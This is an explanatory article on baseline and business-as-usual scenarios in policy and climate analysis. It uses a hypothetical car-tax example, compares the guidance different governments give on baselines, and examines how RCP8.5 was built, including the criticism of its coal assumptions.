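# Business-as-usual baselines in long-run scenarios and why they are mistaken for the status quo

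## What is a baseline scenario, and what is it for?

A baseline scenario describes how some part of the world would develop if a government did not adopt a given policy, or any new policy. Analysts build baselines to have something to compare a policy with. The best-known examples come from climate research, where projections of greenhouse gas emissions run to 2100 and beyond, but budget offices and environmental regulators also depend on them. Many baselines are labelled "business as usual". A baseline need not describe what will probably happen or how things stand now, though readers often take the label to mean one or the other.

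### A tax on inefficient cars

In a hypothetical country, cars emit 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide this year. The country has had a fuel duty for decades, and its government is considering an extra tax on inefficient cars. Population and incomes are growing, so analysts assume that people will drive more. They calculate that in ten years the cars will emit 120 million tonnes a year if the duty stays and the new tax does not pass, and 105 million if the tax passes. The tax would therefore reduce emissions in year ten by 15 million tonnes, the difference between the two projections.

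Emissions rise in both futures. Comparing the 105 with today's 100 would make the tax look like a failure, because the increase includes growth in driving that would have happened without it.

Before the vote, both figures are calculations about the future. *What is a baseline?*, from the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which trains emissions accountants, explains what changes afterwards. Suppose the tax passes and the cars emit 107 million tonnes ten years later. That figure comes from fuel sales, and anyone can check it. The 120 is still a calculation, because the country without the tax never existed. If a recession cut driving in year six, the untaxed country might have emitted only 112 million tonnes, and the tax would have saved 5 million tonnes rather than the 13 million implied by the original baseline. Analysts can revise the baseline to allow for the recession or leave it unchanged,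 but no measurement will confirm either version. If the vote had gone the other way, fuel sales would give the untaxed country's emissions, and the figure for the taxed country would remain a calculation.

A policy's estimated effect can therefore also change even if the policy stays the same. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress, warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the estimated effect of a budget option can change when CBO's baseline changes. The EPA (2024), the US environmental regulator, lists the baseline in its current guidelines for economic analysis among the early choices that can have a "profound impact" on results.

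### Scenario, projection, forecast

The analysts' assumptions about population, incomes, fuel duty and the missing tax together make up a scenario. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario in its glossary, *Annex I* (2022), as a plausible description of the future based on a coherent, internally consistent set of assumptions. Because the assumptions must be consistent, analysts who assumed that incomes would double while nobody bought another car would have to explain why.

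A projection is a model's estimate of what will happen if certain assumptions hold. Both the 120 and the 105 are projections. If the tax passes and the cars emit 107 million tonnes, that does not show the 120 was wrong, because it was calculated for a future without the tax.

A forecast is what the analysts expect to happen, allowing for all likely changes, including changes in policy. Suppose they think the tax has an 80% chance of passing. Their forecast, averaged over the two outcomes, is then 108 million tonnes (0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 120), which is below the baseline. Climate scientists make the same distinction. In the IPCC definitions that CPUC's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* reproduces for Californian utilities, a climate forecast is an attempt to estimate "the actual evolution of the climate", while a climate projection is a simulated response to a scenario.

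A counterfactual is the course events would take if some condition were different. Once the tax is law, the country without the tax is a counterfactual. The baseline scenario is the one against which analysts measure the policy, and here it includes the duty but not the tax. Climate researchers usually compare the baseline with a mitigation scenario, which includes policies that cut greenhouse gas emissions.

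"Status quo" is the most ambiguous of these terms, since it can refer to a level, a trend or a set of rules. In the car case, the level is 100 million tonnes. If emissions have lately been growing by 1 million tonnes a year, the trend leads to 110 million in year ten. The rules are the fuel duty and no tax, and under them the projection is 120 million. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The Better Budget Process Initiative* uses the term in the sense of rules when it describes budget baselines as "projections under the status quo". A reader who takes it to mean the level will misunderstand that description.

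### Three ways to misread a baseline

A baseline can be mistaken for the most likely future. In the car case, the baseline assumes there will be no tax, which has a one-in-five chance of being true. So 120 can be the analysts' best estimate for an untaxed country and still be a poor forecast of what will happen.

Some baselines, however, are best guesses about what would happen under a given condition. GHGMI, writing mainly about projects that sell carbon credits, defines the baseline scenario as the outcome most likely to occur without the intervention. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* describes the agency's baseline as an assessment of how the budget would evolve under existing laws, and says in the same passage that it is not a prediction.

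Century-long climate baselines are generally not meant as forecasts, even of a world without new climate policies. When the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000, it said there was no objective way to assign likelihood to any of them, so the set had no "best guess" or "business-as-usual" case. A climate baseline can therefore differ from what actually happens either because governments adopt new policies or because its assumptions about population, technology or coal were unlikely from the start. The second reason matters for RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate modellers used from about 2011. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) reports that some research papers called it "business as usual", and quotes Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on such scenarios, as replying that it has "never been a likely outcome".

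Reading a baseline as a continuation of today's level is a mistake, because outcomes can change substantially even when laws do not. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that US federal tax and spending laws generally stay as they were on 14 January 2026. Under those laws, it projects that the annual deficit will grow by more than 60 percent, from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, and that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101 to 120 percent of GDP.

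Official documents have encouraged this misreading. An earlier edition of the EPA's guidelines (2010) told analysts to compare "the current state of the world, the baseline scenario" with the world expected under the policy. The next paragraph of the guidelines describes the baseline as the world without the regulation, which differs from the current state whenever the world is changing. GHGMI notes that an analyst who picks a past year as the baseline assumes nothing would have changed since, which may be a good assumption in one situation and a horrible one in another.

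The word "baseline" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary drawn from its fifth assessment, has an entry for each. Physical climate scientists measure warming from a baseline that is a past state or period, such as 1850–1900, for which at least some observations exist. Researchers on emissions policy use the word for a future without further policy, which may never occur.

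One mistake is to treat a no-policy baseline as if it included today's policies. The country in the example already has a fuel duty. Suppose that without the duty or the new tax, its cars would emit 135 million tonnes in year ten. That figure is a no-policy baseline, which leaves out even the measures already in force. The figure of 120 million tonnes comes from a current-policies scenario, which includes only the policies adopted by a stated date. An analyst who measures the tax's effect from 135 million credits it with 15 million tonnes of savings that come from the duty.

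The IPCC's fifth-assessment glossary defines baseline scenarios as assuming no mitigation policies beyond those in force, legislated or planned, but notes that researchers use the term interchangeably with "no policy scenario". "Business as usual" is also used both for scenarios that include existing and planned policies and for scenarios that include none. The difference matters little in a country with almost no climate policy, but it grows with every measure the country adopts.

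The table puts the possible comparisons side by side for year ten, when the cars emit 105 million tonnes with the tax.

| What the reader compares the tax with | Emissions in year ten (million tonnes) | Apparent effect of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level, carried forward | 100 | 5 more |
| The recent trend, carried forward | 110 | 5 fewer |
| Current policies: duty, no tax | 120 | 15 fewer |
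| No policy: neither duty nor tax | 135 | 30 fewer |

### Who makes climate scenarios

One team of analysts can assess a car tax with a spreadsheet, but a climate scenario passes through several research communities. Public arguments about baselines often blame the wrong community.

The emissions come from teams that run integrated assessment models, which link population, the economy, energy and land use. A team begins with a storyline about how societies develop, adds assumptions about technology costs and climate policy, and computes emissions and land use for the rest of the century. Different models produce different results from the same brief. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the newest set of scenarios wrote mostly qualitative outlines, asked modelling teams for several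 numerical versions of each, and chose one version as the "marker" to hand on. The table of markers in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) lists seven scenarios, each from a different model.

The teams deliberately leave out the damage climate change does to farming, energy use and economic growth, so even the highest-emission scenario describes an economy that warming does not hurt. Van Vuuren and colleagues give two reasons. Researchers who study impacts will use the results to estimate that damage, and would count it twice if it were already included. Integrated assessment models also represent the damage too patchily for a partial version to be useful. Other researchers therefore have to add impacts and adaptation before the scenarios give a full picture of a future world.

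Climate modellers then feed a path of emissions or concentrations into Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and, in many cases, the carbon cycle, to calculate temperature, rainfall and other variables. The runs take a lot of computing time, so the field shares a handful of scenarios. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), part of the World Climate Research Programme, coordinates the work in rounds of six to eight years. In each round, modelling centres run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. The IPCC's fifth assessment used results from the fifth round, CMIP5, and its sixth assessment used results from CMIP6. CMIP7, now under way, will provide results for the seventh.

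In the CMIP6 round, the work from emissions modelling to the final climate runs lasted from 2015 to 2020. By the time the climate results came out, five years of the "future" in those scenarios had already passed.

The IPCC assesses scenarios after researchers have published them. This division of roles became a public issue in May 2026, when President Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its own projections, RCP8.5, were wrong. The IPCC replied on 20 May that it does not conduct research or run models, and that it owns neither the new scenarios nor those in its sixth assessment. More careful outlets also got the authorship wrong. The Eos headline *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* credits the IPCC with a decision that belonged to the researchers who design the scenarios.

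The IPCC developed its own emissions scenarios in 1990 and 1992, and in 1996 it decided to produce a new set, which appeared in 2000. Research groups outside the IPCC developed the pathways that followed, including RCP8.5.

### What the numbers in the names mean

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". The four pathways are RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, and the number in each name is the pathway's approximate radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is how much an outside driver, such as extra carbon dioxide in the air, changes the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it loses to space.

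People sometimes mistake the 8.5 in RCP8.5 for degrees of warming. The IPCC's fifth assessment gave a best estimate for that scenario of 4.3°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. The range is wide because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to a given forcing.

Names from the following round have two parts. In SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "SSP5" identifies one of five "shared socioeconomic pathways", which are storylines about population, economic growth and technology. The "8.5" is again the forcing. The same storyline can lead to different forcing levels, depending on the climate policies that modellers add to it.

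Readers therefore cannot tell from the forcing number alone whether a scenario is a baseline. The IPCC explains in its 2022 glossary that "representative" means each pathway is only one of many scenarios that could lead to the same forcing. A middling level might come from fast growth with strict climate policy, or from slow growth with hardly any. The CMIP7 scenarios are named for their emissions, such as High, Medium and Low, instead of their forcing numbers.

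## What can "doing nothing" mean?

In the car example, doing nothing meant leaving out the new tax and keeping the fuel duty. That was easy to write down because the duty never changed. But real laws expire, legislatures renew some of them, and ministers announce plans that may or may not become law. An analyst describing the future without a new policy has to decide how to treat these possibilities. Analysts use at least six rules for this, and the rules can give quite different numbers for the same country.

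### Six rules for one country

Suppose parliament introduced the fuel duty as a temporary measure, and the present act expires at the end of year four. So far parliament has renewed the duty every time and raised the rate a little each time. The government has also published a plan to pay owners to scrap old cars from year three, but has not put a bill to parliament. As before, cars emit 100 million tonnes today, and the question is what they would emit in year ten without the extra tax on inefficient cars.

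An analyst can assume no climate policy at all. Here that means removing the duty from the first year of the projection onward, which gives the no-policy baseline of 135 million tonnes. The analyst is then holding fixed a rule the country does not have, and so has to guess how people would drive if petrol were cheaper than anyone remembers.

Freezing policy at a date means keeping every measure in force on that day at the strength it had then. The fuel duty stays at today's rate while driving, incomes and car prices continue to change, and emissions reach 120 million tonnes. The analyst also has to say whether to freeze the duty at 50 cents a litre or to freeze its purchasing power, because 50 cents is worth less each year as other prices rise.

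Following the law as written means letting the duty lapse after year four, as scheduled. People then start buying cars that use more fuel, and emissions reach 130 million tonnes by year ten. They don't reach 135 million because some of the fuel-efficient cars from the duty years are still on the road. US budget analysts take roughly this approach in one of their two baselines. The approach is attractive because nobody has to guess how legislators will vote.

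But parliament has never let the duty lapse, and a projection in which it does may seem naive to people who know the country. An analyst can instead extend current practice by assuming that parliament will keep renewing the duty and raising it slightly, which gives 116 million tonnes. This approach holds a trend in lawmakers' behaviour fixed, and the analyst has to judge how many past renewals are enough to establish one.

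The analyst can also assume that the government carries out its announced plans. If the duty stays at today's rate and the scrappage scheme runs from year three, emissions come to 113 million tonnes. This baseline treats a rule that does not exist yet as fixed. Whether governments will carry out such plans is uncertain enough that the International Energy Agency runs separate scenarios for policies in law and policies that governments have only proposed.

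The last rule, which continues current effort, is the hardest to define. One analyst might hold the level of effort fixed by keeping the duty at its current share of a driver's income. Because incomes are growing, the rate then has to rise faster than it did at past renewals, and emissions come to 111 million tonnes. Another analyst might measure effort by results and continue the trend. If emissions per kilometre have been falling by 1 percent a year and people will drive 30 percent further in year ten, continuing that pace gives about 118 million tonnes (100 × 1.3 × 0.99¹⁰). Both analysts can fairly describe their scenario as a continuation of current effort.

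| Rule | What the analyst holds fixed | Emissions in year ten (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | A rule the country does not have: no duty | 135 |
| Law as written | The present rule, with its expiry date | 130 |
| Policy frozen at a date | The present rule, at today's rate | 120 |
| Current effort, measured by results | A trend: 1 percent less per kilometre each year | 118 |
| Current practice extended | A trend in what parliament does | 116 |
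| Announced plans carried out | The present rule plus one not yet made | 113 |
| Current effort, measured by cost to drivers | A level: duty as a share of income | 111 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by 24 million tonnes, more than the 15 million that the new tax would save in the original example, even though they all use the same assumptions about population, incomes and how cars work. The term "current-policies scenario" fits both the 120 and the 130, because a cut-off date determines which policies count but not what happens when one of them expires.

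### What the glossaries define

*Glossary, Acronyms and Chemical Symbols* (Allwood, Bosetti and colleagues, 2014) defines a baseline scenario for the IPCC's fifth assessment but does not specify which of these rules to use. For the car country, counting policies already in force could give 120 or 130 million tonnes, and including planned policies, which the definition also allows, lowers the figure to 113. The looser "no policy" usage in the same entry gives 135, so two teams could both follow the entry and arrive at baselines 22 million tonnes apart.

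According to the same entry, "business as usual" has fallen out of favour because the idea is "hard to fathom" in century-long projections of society and the economy. People can more or less agree on which arrangements are usual over ten years, but over a hundred, the fuels, the industries and some of the governments may all change. Allwood and colleagues still use the phrase elsewhere in the glossary, where they call a mitigation project "additional" if it goes beyond a business-as-usual level, or baseline. They concede that additionality is difficult to establish because the baseline is counterfactual.

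In definitions that CPUC reproduces, the IPCC's sixth assessment instead describes a baseline or reference scenario as the starting point for comparing two or more scenarios and leaves its policy content open. A reference scenario may assume no climate policies, or those in place or planned at the time of the study. It may even be a climate-policy scenario itself. For example, a researcher estimating the cost of a ten-year delay in climate action needs prompt action as the reference. In research on the causes of past warming, the reference can be a history in which humans emitted no greenhouse gases. This definition better reflects how researchers use the word, but readers can no longer infer anything about policy from "baseline" alone.

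The sixth assessment narrowed the meaning of "business as usual" to a scenario that adds no policies to those currently in place and in which social and economic development is consistent with recent trends. For the car country, this definition excludes the figure of 135, which assumes that an existing duty is dropped, and the figure of 113, which assumes that a plan is added.

The American Meteorological Society's glossary of meteorology defines *business as usual* in close to the opposite way, as implying "no actions specifically directed at limiting greenhouse emissions" by governments, companies or individuals. This goes further than a no-policy baseline because it also excludes voluntary action, and what it excludes depends on motive. If parliament introduced the fuel duty to pay for roads, the duty stays in the scenario and emissions are 120 million tonnes. If parliament introduced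 it to protect the climate, the duty presumably has to be removed, and emissions are 135 million tonnes. Two countries with the same duties and cars could therefore have different baselines. Similarly, the scenario includes an electric car bought to save money but not the same model bought out of concern for the climate.

*Business-as-usual (bau)*, a one-line entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research, describes a case in which future developments follow those of the past and policies do not change. This raises another difficulty, because both conditions can hold only if policy did not change in the past either. In the car example, parliament has raised the duty at every renewal, so an analyst can continue past developments or leave policy unchanged, but cannot do both.

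### What governments tell their analysts to do

Glossary editors can record several uses of a term, but officials who assess a proposal need to be told which one to apply. Governments have given them quite different instructions.

*The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on judging proposals that spend public money, defines business as usual as the outcome expected if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. It warns that this "does not mean doing nothing". Officials have to work out how people and organisations will pursue their own aims without the new policy, and what public bodies will do with their existing budgets. Of the six rules, this definition is closest to continuing current effort, with effort measured in money.

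Under the guidance, officials also consider a "do minimum", an intervention that just meets the proposal's objectives and adds nothing beyond them. It is easy to mistake for a baseline. Suppose the car country wants to hold emissions to 110 million tonnes in year ten. If business as usual would lead to 120, the do minimum is whatever modest package brings emissions down to 110. In the guidance's example, a road programme for five cities, business as usual means building no new links and keeping the current maintenance services. The smallest options are to link two of the cities and to refurbish existing highways. Officials must drop any option that fails the objectives, except business as usual, which stays on the shortlist even when it is unacceptable so that the other options can be compared with it.

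The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) uses a "no-policy-change" scenario as the benchmark. Analysts include all relevant national, EU and global policies that they assume will remain in force. They may also include Commission proposals that the EU's legislators have not yet adopted. If the legislators are clearly going to pass something substantially different from what the Commission proposed, analysts should include that expected outcome instead. A no-policy-change scenario can therefore include a change of policy and a prediction of how negotiations over it will end.

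The European Commission gives analysts two options for policies with an expiry date. If a full evaluation has found the policy ineffective, they can let it lapse in the baseline and measure any replacement against no policy. They should avoid this if there are clear political commitments to keep the policy for other reasons. If the evaluation has found the policy effective, they can assume that it continues past its formal end. They should then usually add an explicit option to repeal it, which shows what the EU would lose by not acting.

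A favourable evaluation of the fuel duty would put the baseline at 120 million tonnes, and an unfavourable one would put it at 130 million. The scenario that analysts will use to judge later policies therefore depends on an opinion about whether the duty works. This is partly defensible, since legislators are probably more likely to renew laws that work. But the analyst is then predicting a vote, as the exception for political commitments more or less implies.

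US agencies analyse regulations using a method that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out in Circular A-4. OMB issued the circular in 2003 and proposed no changes until April 2023, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* by Febrizio, Hay and Xie. It finished a revision that November, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. Under that text, agencies compare a regulation with the world they would expect without it. This baseline is a conditional best guess, so when a law is due to expire, the agency has to judge whether it really will.

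A separate US law, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires federal agencies to study alternatives, including "no action", before they take major actions that affect the environment. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981) gave "no action" two meanings. When an agency updates the plan for land it already manages, no action means no change from current management. The Council thought an alternative with no management at all would be "a useless academic exercise" (reproduced in US Fish and Wildlife Service [USFWS], 2020). When an agency is deciding on a new project, such as a dam, no action means the project does not go ahead.

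The scenario the Council dismissed as useless for land plans is very close to the no-policy baseline that climate modellers build on purpose. Both can be right, because a land manager choosing between two plans learns little from imagining the land without rangers, while a researcher who wants to know the combined effect of all climate policy needs a scenario with none.

The Council has since withdrawn the guidance, as its page of *Archived Guidance & Memos* shows. It probably did so on 29 June 2026, the date that the Department of Energy's *Notification of Withdrawal of Certain CEQ Guidance Documents* (2026) gives for a batch of withdrawals. The regulations that the guidance explained had already been rescinded on 11 April 2025, according to *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), a memorandum from the Council's chairman to federal agencies. The statute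 still mentions a no action alternative. Since Congress amended it in 2023, it has called for agencies to analyse "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing the proposed agency action". That wording does not settle which reading applies, and it covers the harm from not acting but not the benefit.

### Static and dynamic baselines

A static baseline holds conditions constant at their present level or at that of some past year. A dynamic baseline includes continuing changes in population, incomes, prices and technology, and leaves out only the policy under study.

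The European Commission illustrates the difference with cars too. Suppose a government wants to cut emissions from road transport below today's level, and requires cars to become 10 percent more fuel-efficient. If today's emissions are 100 and people drive as much as they do now, the requirement cuts emissions to 90. If total distance grows by 20 percent, emissions rise to 120 without the requirement and to 108 with it. The requirement prevents more emissions in the second case, 12 units instead of 10, but the government misses its target because emissions are still 8 percent above today's. Against a static baseline of 100, the requirement would look like a failure, as the car tax did. The Commission therefore advises comparing a policy's results with the baseline for the same future year.

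Static baselines are still useful. Anyone can check them, since they rest on a measurement, and over a few months so little else changes that the two kinds of baseline may nearly coincide. When officials look back at a policy, the Commission lets them compare its results with the situation before it started, the no-change scenario from the original assessment, or the result they had expected by then. The choice can change the conclusion, since the efficiency requirement would look bad compared with the starting point but good compared with the no-change scenario.

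Most real baselines are static in some respects and dynamic in others. The 120 million tonnes for the car country, for example, comes from growing traffic and a frozen duty. The label "dynamic" therefore means little unless the analyst says what changes. Dynamic baselines also become outdated, as the recession in the car example showed, so the Commission tells analysts to check whether a baseline's assumptions still hold before reusing it.

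### Why no rule is neutral

No rule for defining "doing nothing" is neutral, as the vote on renewing the fuel duty shows. Measured against the law as written, under which the duty expires, renewing it at its present rate cuts emissions in year ten from 130 to 120 million tonnes, and parliament appears to have done something for the climate. Measured against policy frozen at today's settings, renewal saves nothing, and letting the duty lapse adds 10 million tonnes. The vote and the cars are the same in both cases, but the analyst's choice of rule determines whether the duty or its expiry counts as normal.

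Announced plans raise the same problem. A bill that sets up the scrappage scheme saves 7 million tonnes against the frozen-duty baseline, but nothing against a baseline of announced plans, which already includes the scheme. Under the second baseline, cancelling the scheme before it has scrapped a single car would count as a policy that raises emissions. A government can gain from the first baseline if it wants credit for the new law, or from the second if it wants its projections to look good before the law passes.

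Even if every figure in the table above were carefully estimated, the highest and lowest would still differ by 24 million tonnes, because they follow different rules for defining the baseline. The UK government rightly warns that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes intervention look too attractive, and that understating them does the reverse. That warning is about errors in applying a single rule. Officials also cannot avoid choosing a baseline. RPC (2020), the committee that reviews British regulatory assessments, points out that they can assess a policy's impact only against some alternative state of the world without it.

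The question being asked usually favours one rule over the others, so the choice is not arbitrary. Someone who wants to know what all climate policy has achieved needs a baseline without any. For a vote on renewal, the law as written is a strong candidate, since it describes what happens if parliament does not vote. For planning how much road fuel the country will need, what parliament tends to do probably matters most. Problems arise when people use a number from one of these exercises to answer a different question.

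As a modest remedy, the British guidance says officials should usually present the costs and benefits of each option in full, rather than set business as usual to zero and list only the differences. Readers who see "120 million tonnes without the tax, 105 with it" can ask where the 120 came from, but they may not realise that figure exists if they see only "saves 15 million tonnes".

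## How is a century-long baseline built?

The analysts in the car country looked ten years ahead, and their hardest decision was what to assume about a fuel duty. A team building a baseline to 2100 faces the same kind of decision about policy, and must also make assumptions about population, income and fuel use. Over so long a period, small differences in those assumptions can matter more than the rule for handling policy.

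### Four factors

Analysts usually split carbon dioxide emissions from energy into four factors. The equation they use is the Kaya identity, which takes its name from the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya:

*emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy*

In round numbers close to today's, 8 billion people with an average income of $12,500 have a total income of $100 trillion a year. If each dollar of income takes 6 megajoules of energy, the world uses 600 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a trillion megajoules). If each megajoule releases 67 grams of carbon dioxide, emissions are about 40 billion tonnes a year.

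The identity is true by definition, because population, income and energy cancel out and leave emissions on both sides. So it can't predict anything. It is useful because people can argue about each factor separately, and because the yearly growth rates of the four factors very nearly add up to the growth rate of emissions.

The table starts from 40 billion tonnes a year and runs for 75 years. The starting figure is a fair round number for today's emissions. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, from an international group of researchers who track emissions, projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels this year and 43.3 billion including deforestation and other land-use change.

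| Population | Income per person | Energy per unit of income | Carbon per unit of energy | Net change per year | Emissions after 75 years (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5% | +1.5% | −0.8% | −0.2% | +1.0% | 84 |
| +0.3% | +1.5% | −1.0% | −0.3% | +0.5% | 58 |
| +0.1% | +1.5% | −1.4% | −0.7% | −0.5% | 27 |

(Strictly, the four rates multiply. Doing it that way lowers each result by less than a billion tonnes.)

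The annual rates in the first and second rows differ by no more than 0.2 percentage points for any factor, too little for most people to notice in a decade of statistics. Yet final emissions differ by 26 billion tonnes, about two-thirds of what the world emits now. Final emissions in the first row are three times those in the third, although people are equally rich in both.

The table also doesn't show whether there is any climate policy. In the third row, energy might become cleaner because governments taxed coal, or because solar panels became so cheap that nobody wanted coal. Only in the second case would the row be a no-policy baseline.

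Recent history doesn't settle which row to use. Fossil emissions are on course to fall by 0.4% in 2026, close to the net rate in the third row, but the Global Carbon Budget attributes this partly to oil disruption from the conflict in Iran. A decade is a better guide, though still not a good one. According to the IPCC, between 2010 and 2019 population growth added 1.2% a year to emissions and rising income per person added 2.3%, while falling energy use per unit of income took off 2% and cleaner energy 0.3%. If all four rates continued for 75 years, emissions would pass 90 billion tonnes, more than in any row of the table. But the population would also reach nearly 20 billion, while even RCP8.5, which has an unusually large population, stops at 12 billion. A modelling team therefore has to decide which trends will fade, and when, rather than extend them all.

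### From storyline to emissions in RCP8.5

A team bases those decisions on a storyline. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes how a team at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, did this. They used a storyline called A2 from the scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000, in a version that some of them had revised in 2007. In the A2 world, regions trade little energy or technology and rely on their own fuel. Poor countries catch up with rich ones slowly, and the population grows throughout the century.

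Modelers could put any four numbers into the Kaya identity, including ones that make no sense together, so they use the storyline to rule out those combinations. In A2, slow economic growth goes with slow technical progress, so people keep using a lot of energy for each dollar they earn.

The team then quantified the story. World population reaches 12 billion in 2100, and the world economy reaches about $250 trillion in 2005 dollars, or roughly $20,000 per person, well below the median of the scenarios then published. Energy use per unit of income falls by 0.5% a year, compared with about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. Over a century, a 1% annual fall cuts the energy needed for a dollar of income by 63%, while a 0.5% fall cuts it by only 39%, so at the slower rate the same economy needs about 65% more energy in the final year.

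The team then worked out where the energy would come from using MESSAGE, an integrated assessment model that calculates the cheapest way for 11 world regions to meet their demand, given the costs and limits that its users enter. Demand almost triples over the century. The team assumed that each doubling of renewable capacity would cut its cost by less than 10%, so renewables stay expensive. Easily extracted oil and gas run short, their prices roughly double by mid-century, and it becomes worthwhile to turn coal into liquid fuel. By 2100 the world uses almost ten times as much coal as at the start of the century. After 2050, however, a large share of electricity comes from nuclear power and biomass.

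The Kaya identity covers only carbon dioxide from energy, so the team needed other models for farms and forests. In the baseline, cropland expands by about 300 million hectares over the century to feed the larger population. Total greenhouse gas emissions roughly triple by 2100, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Energy accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, and most of the rest comes from fertiliser, livestock and rice fields. The team then adjusted the figures to match historical records in the starting years and mapped air pollution worldwide, because climate modellers needed to know where it would be.

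RCP8.5 is a no-policy baseline only for climate. Riahi and colleagues included the air-pollution laws that governments had passed or planned up to 2030, and assumed these would be tightened later as people became richer. In the scenario, power companies therefore filter sulphur out of their smoke even as coal use rises tenfold.

### Where RCP8.5 stood among other baselines

RCP8.5 was one of four pathways that researchers picked from published work. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) reports that 37 of the 324 scenarios reviewed met the technical requirements, and that these came from seven modelling teams. The researchers wanted the pathways about 2 watts per square metre apart so that climate models would give clearly different results. They also wanted an even number of pathways so that users could not simply adopt the middle one.

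They placed RCP8.5 near the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines in the literature, and found about 40 published scenarios with similar forcing. Most no-policy scenarios ended the century with emissions of 15 to 20 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or 55 to 73 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That range includes the middle row of the table above but not the top one.

The 90th percentile here is based on a count of published scenarios, so it does not mean a one-in-ten chance. Modellers publish scenarios for many reasons, including to explore extremes. If ten teams published the same high-coal scenario, the percentile would shift without any change in the actual future. Van Vuuren and colleagues said that they attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of the four scenarios.

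Detlef van Vuuren went further, telling Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, that 8.5 watts per square metre was not the most likely level even without climate policy. Emissions get that high only if several factors raise them together, such as high population growth and heavy coal use. Many more combinations lead to 6 or 7, including high population with low economic growth, or the reverse. Similarly, two dice can add up to seven in six ways but to twelve in only one.

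The argument holds if the factors vary more or less independently. Storylines deliberately link them, and if slow growth, large families and poor technology do tend to occur together, extreme outcomes are less rare than they would be if the factors were independent. In RCP8.5, though, two of the factors offset each other. The population is very large but fairly poor, so the total size of the economy is unremarkable for the literature. The scenario is extreme mainly because it uses so much energy per dollar of output and continues to rely on fossil fuels to supply it. RCP6.0 relies on fossil fuels almost as heavily, but its energy use per dollar is middling.

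The successor scenario, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same forcing as RCP8.5 from nearly opposite assumptions. RCP8.5 describes a crowded, poor world. In SSP5-8.5, according to Hausfather, population peaks around 2050 and falls back to roughly the 2019 level by 2100, while incomes grow very fast. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are about 20% higher than in RCP8.5, and emissions of other greenhouse gases are lower. Modellers tried five storylines and could reach 8.5 with only this one. Both scenarios assume that the world burns enormous amounts of coal, which is the assumption critics have attacked most.

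### Why the models returned to coal

*Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2017) traces the coal in these scenarios to a method that the energy economist Hans-Holger Rogner published in 1997. Mining companies distinguish reserves, which they have explored and could extract profitably today, from resources, which are everything else in the ground. Rogner reasonably argued that a study of a century should not count only today's reserves, because people keep finding ways to turn resources into reserves.

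To estimate how much fuel would become available and at what cost, Rogner took the highest plausible figures for the oil, gas and coal in the ground. He then assumed that extraction would become 1% more productive every year as companies learned from experience. At that rate, a barrel that costs $40 to extract today would cost about $24 in 50 years. Finally, he priced every deposit as if all those future gains had already arrived. He arrived at a vast supply of fossil fuel at costs not much above mid-1990s market prices.

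In a model that minimizes energy costs, a supply like that works as a backstop because more coal is always available when oil becomes expensive or demand rises. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that modellers had drawn on Rogner's method for all four RCPs and for the main versions of the later SSP scenarios. They also found that nobody had properly tested the assumed learning rate against the history of coal mining, where productivity had risen in some regions and fallen in others. Rogner himself had said that 1% might be much too high or much too low.

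A second criticism is that reserve figures depend on what companies have reason to look for. Oil companies have little reason to pay to confirm oil they won't sell for half a century, so known reserves of oil and gas have stayed at around 30 to 50 years' worth of production for decades. Reported coal reserves have often been enough for 100 to 900 years. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016) point out in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* that energy studies commonly took reserve-to-production ratios of 300 years or more as a sign of virtually unlimited coal. When a modeller takes both figures at face value and lets demand grow to 2100, oil appears to run short around the middle of the century but coal does not. Part of the return to coal may therefore reflect how companies count reserves.

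To check this, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi looked at 200 baselines from the IPCC's fifth assessment. The balance between coal and oil tended to shift towards coal between about 2030 and 2050, roughly where the information on oil ends. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because real scarcity of oil would cause a shift at the same time. They acknowledge that the turning points could reflect rising oil costs.

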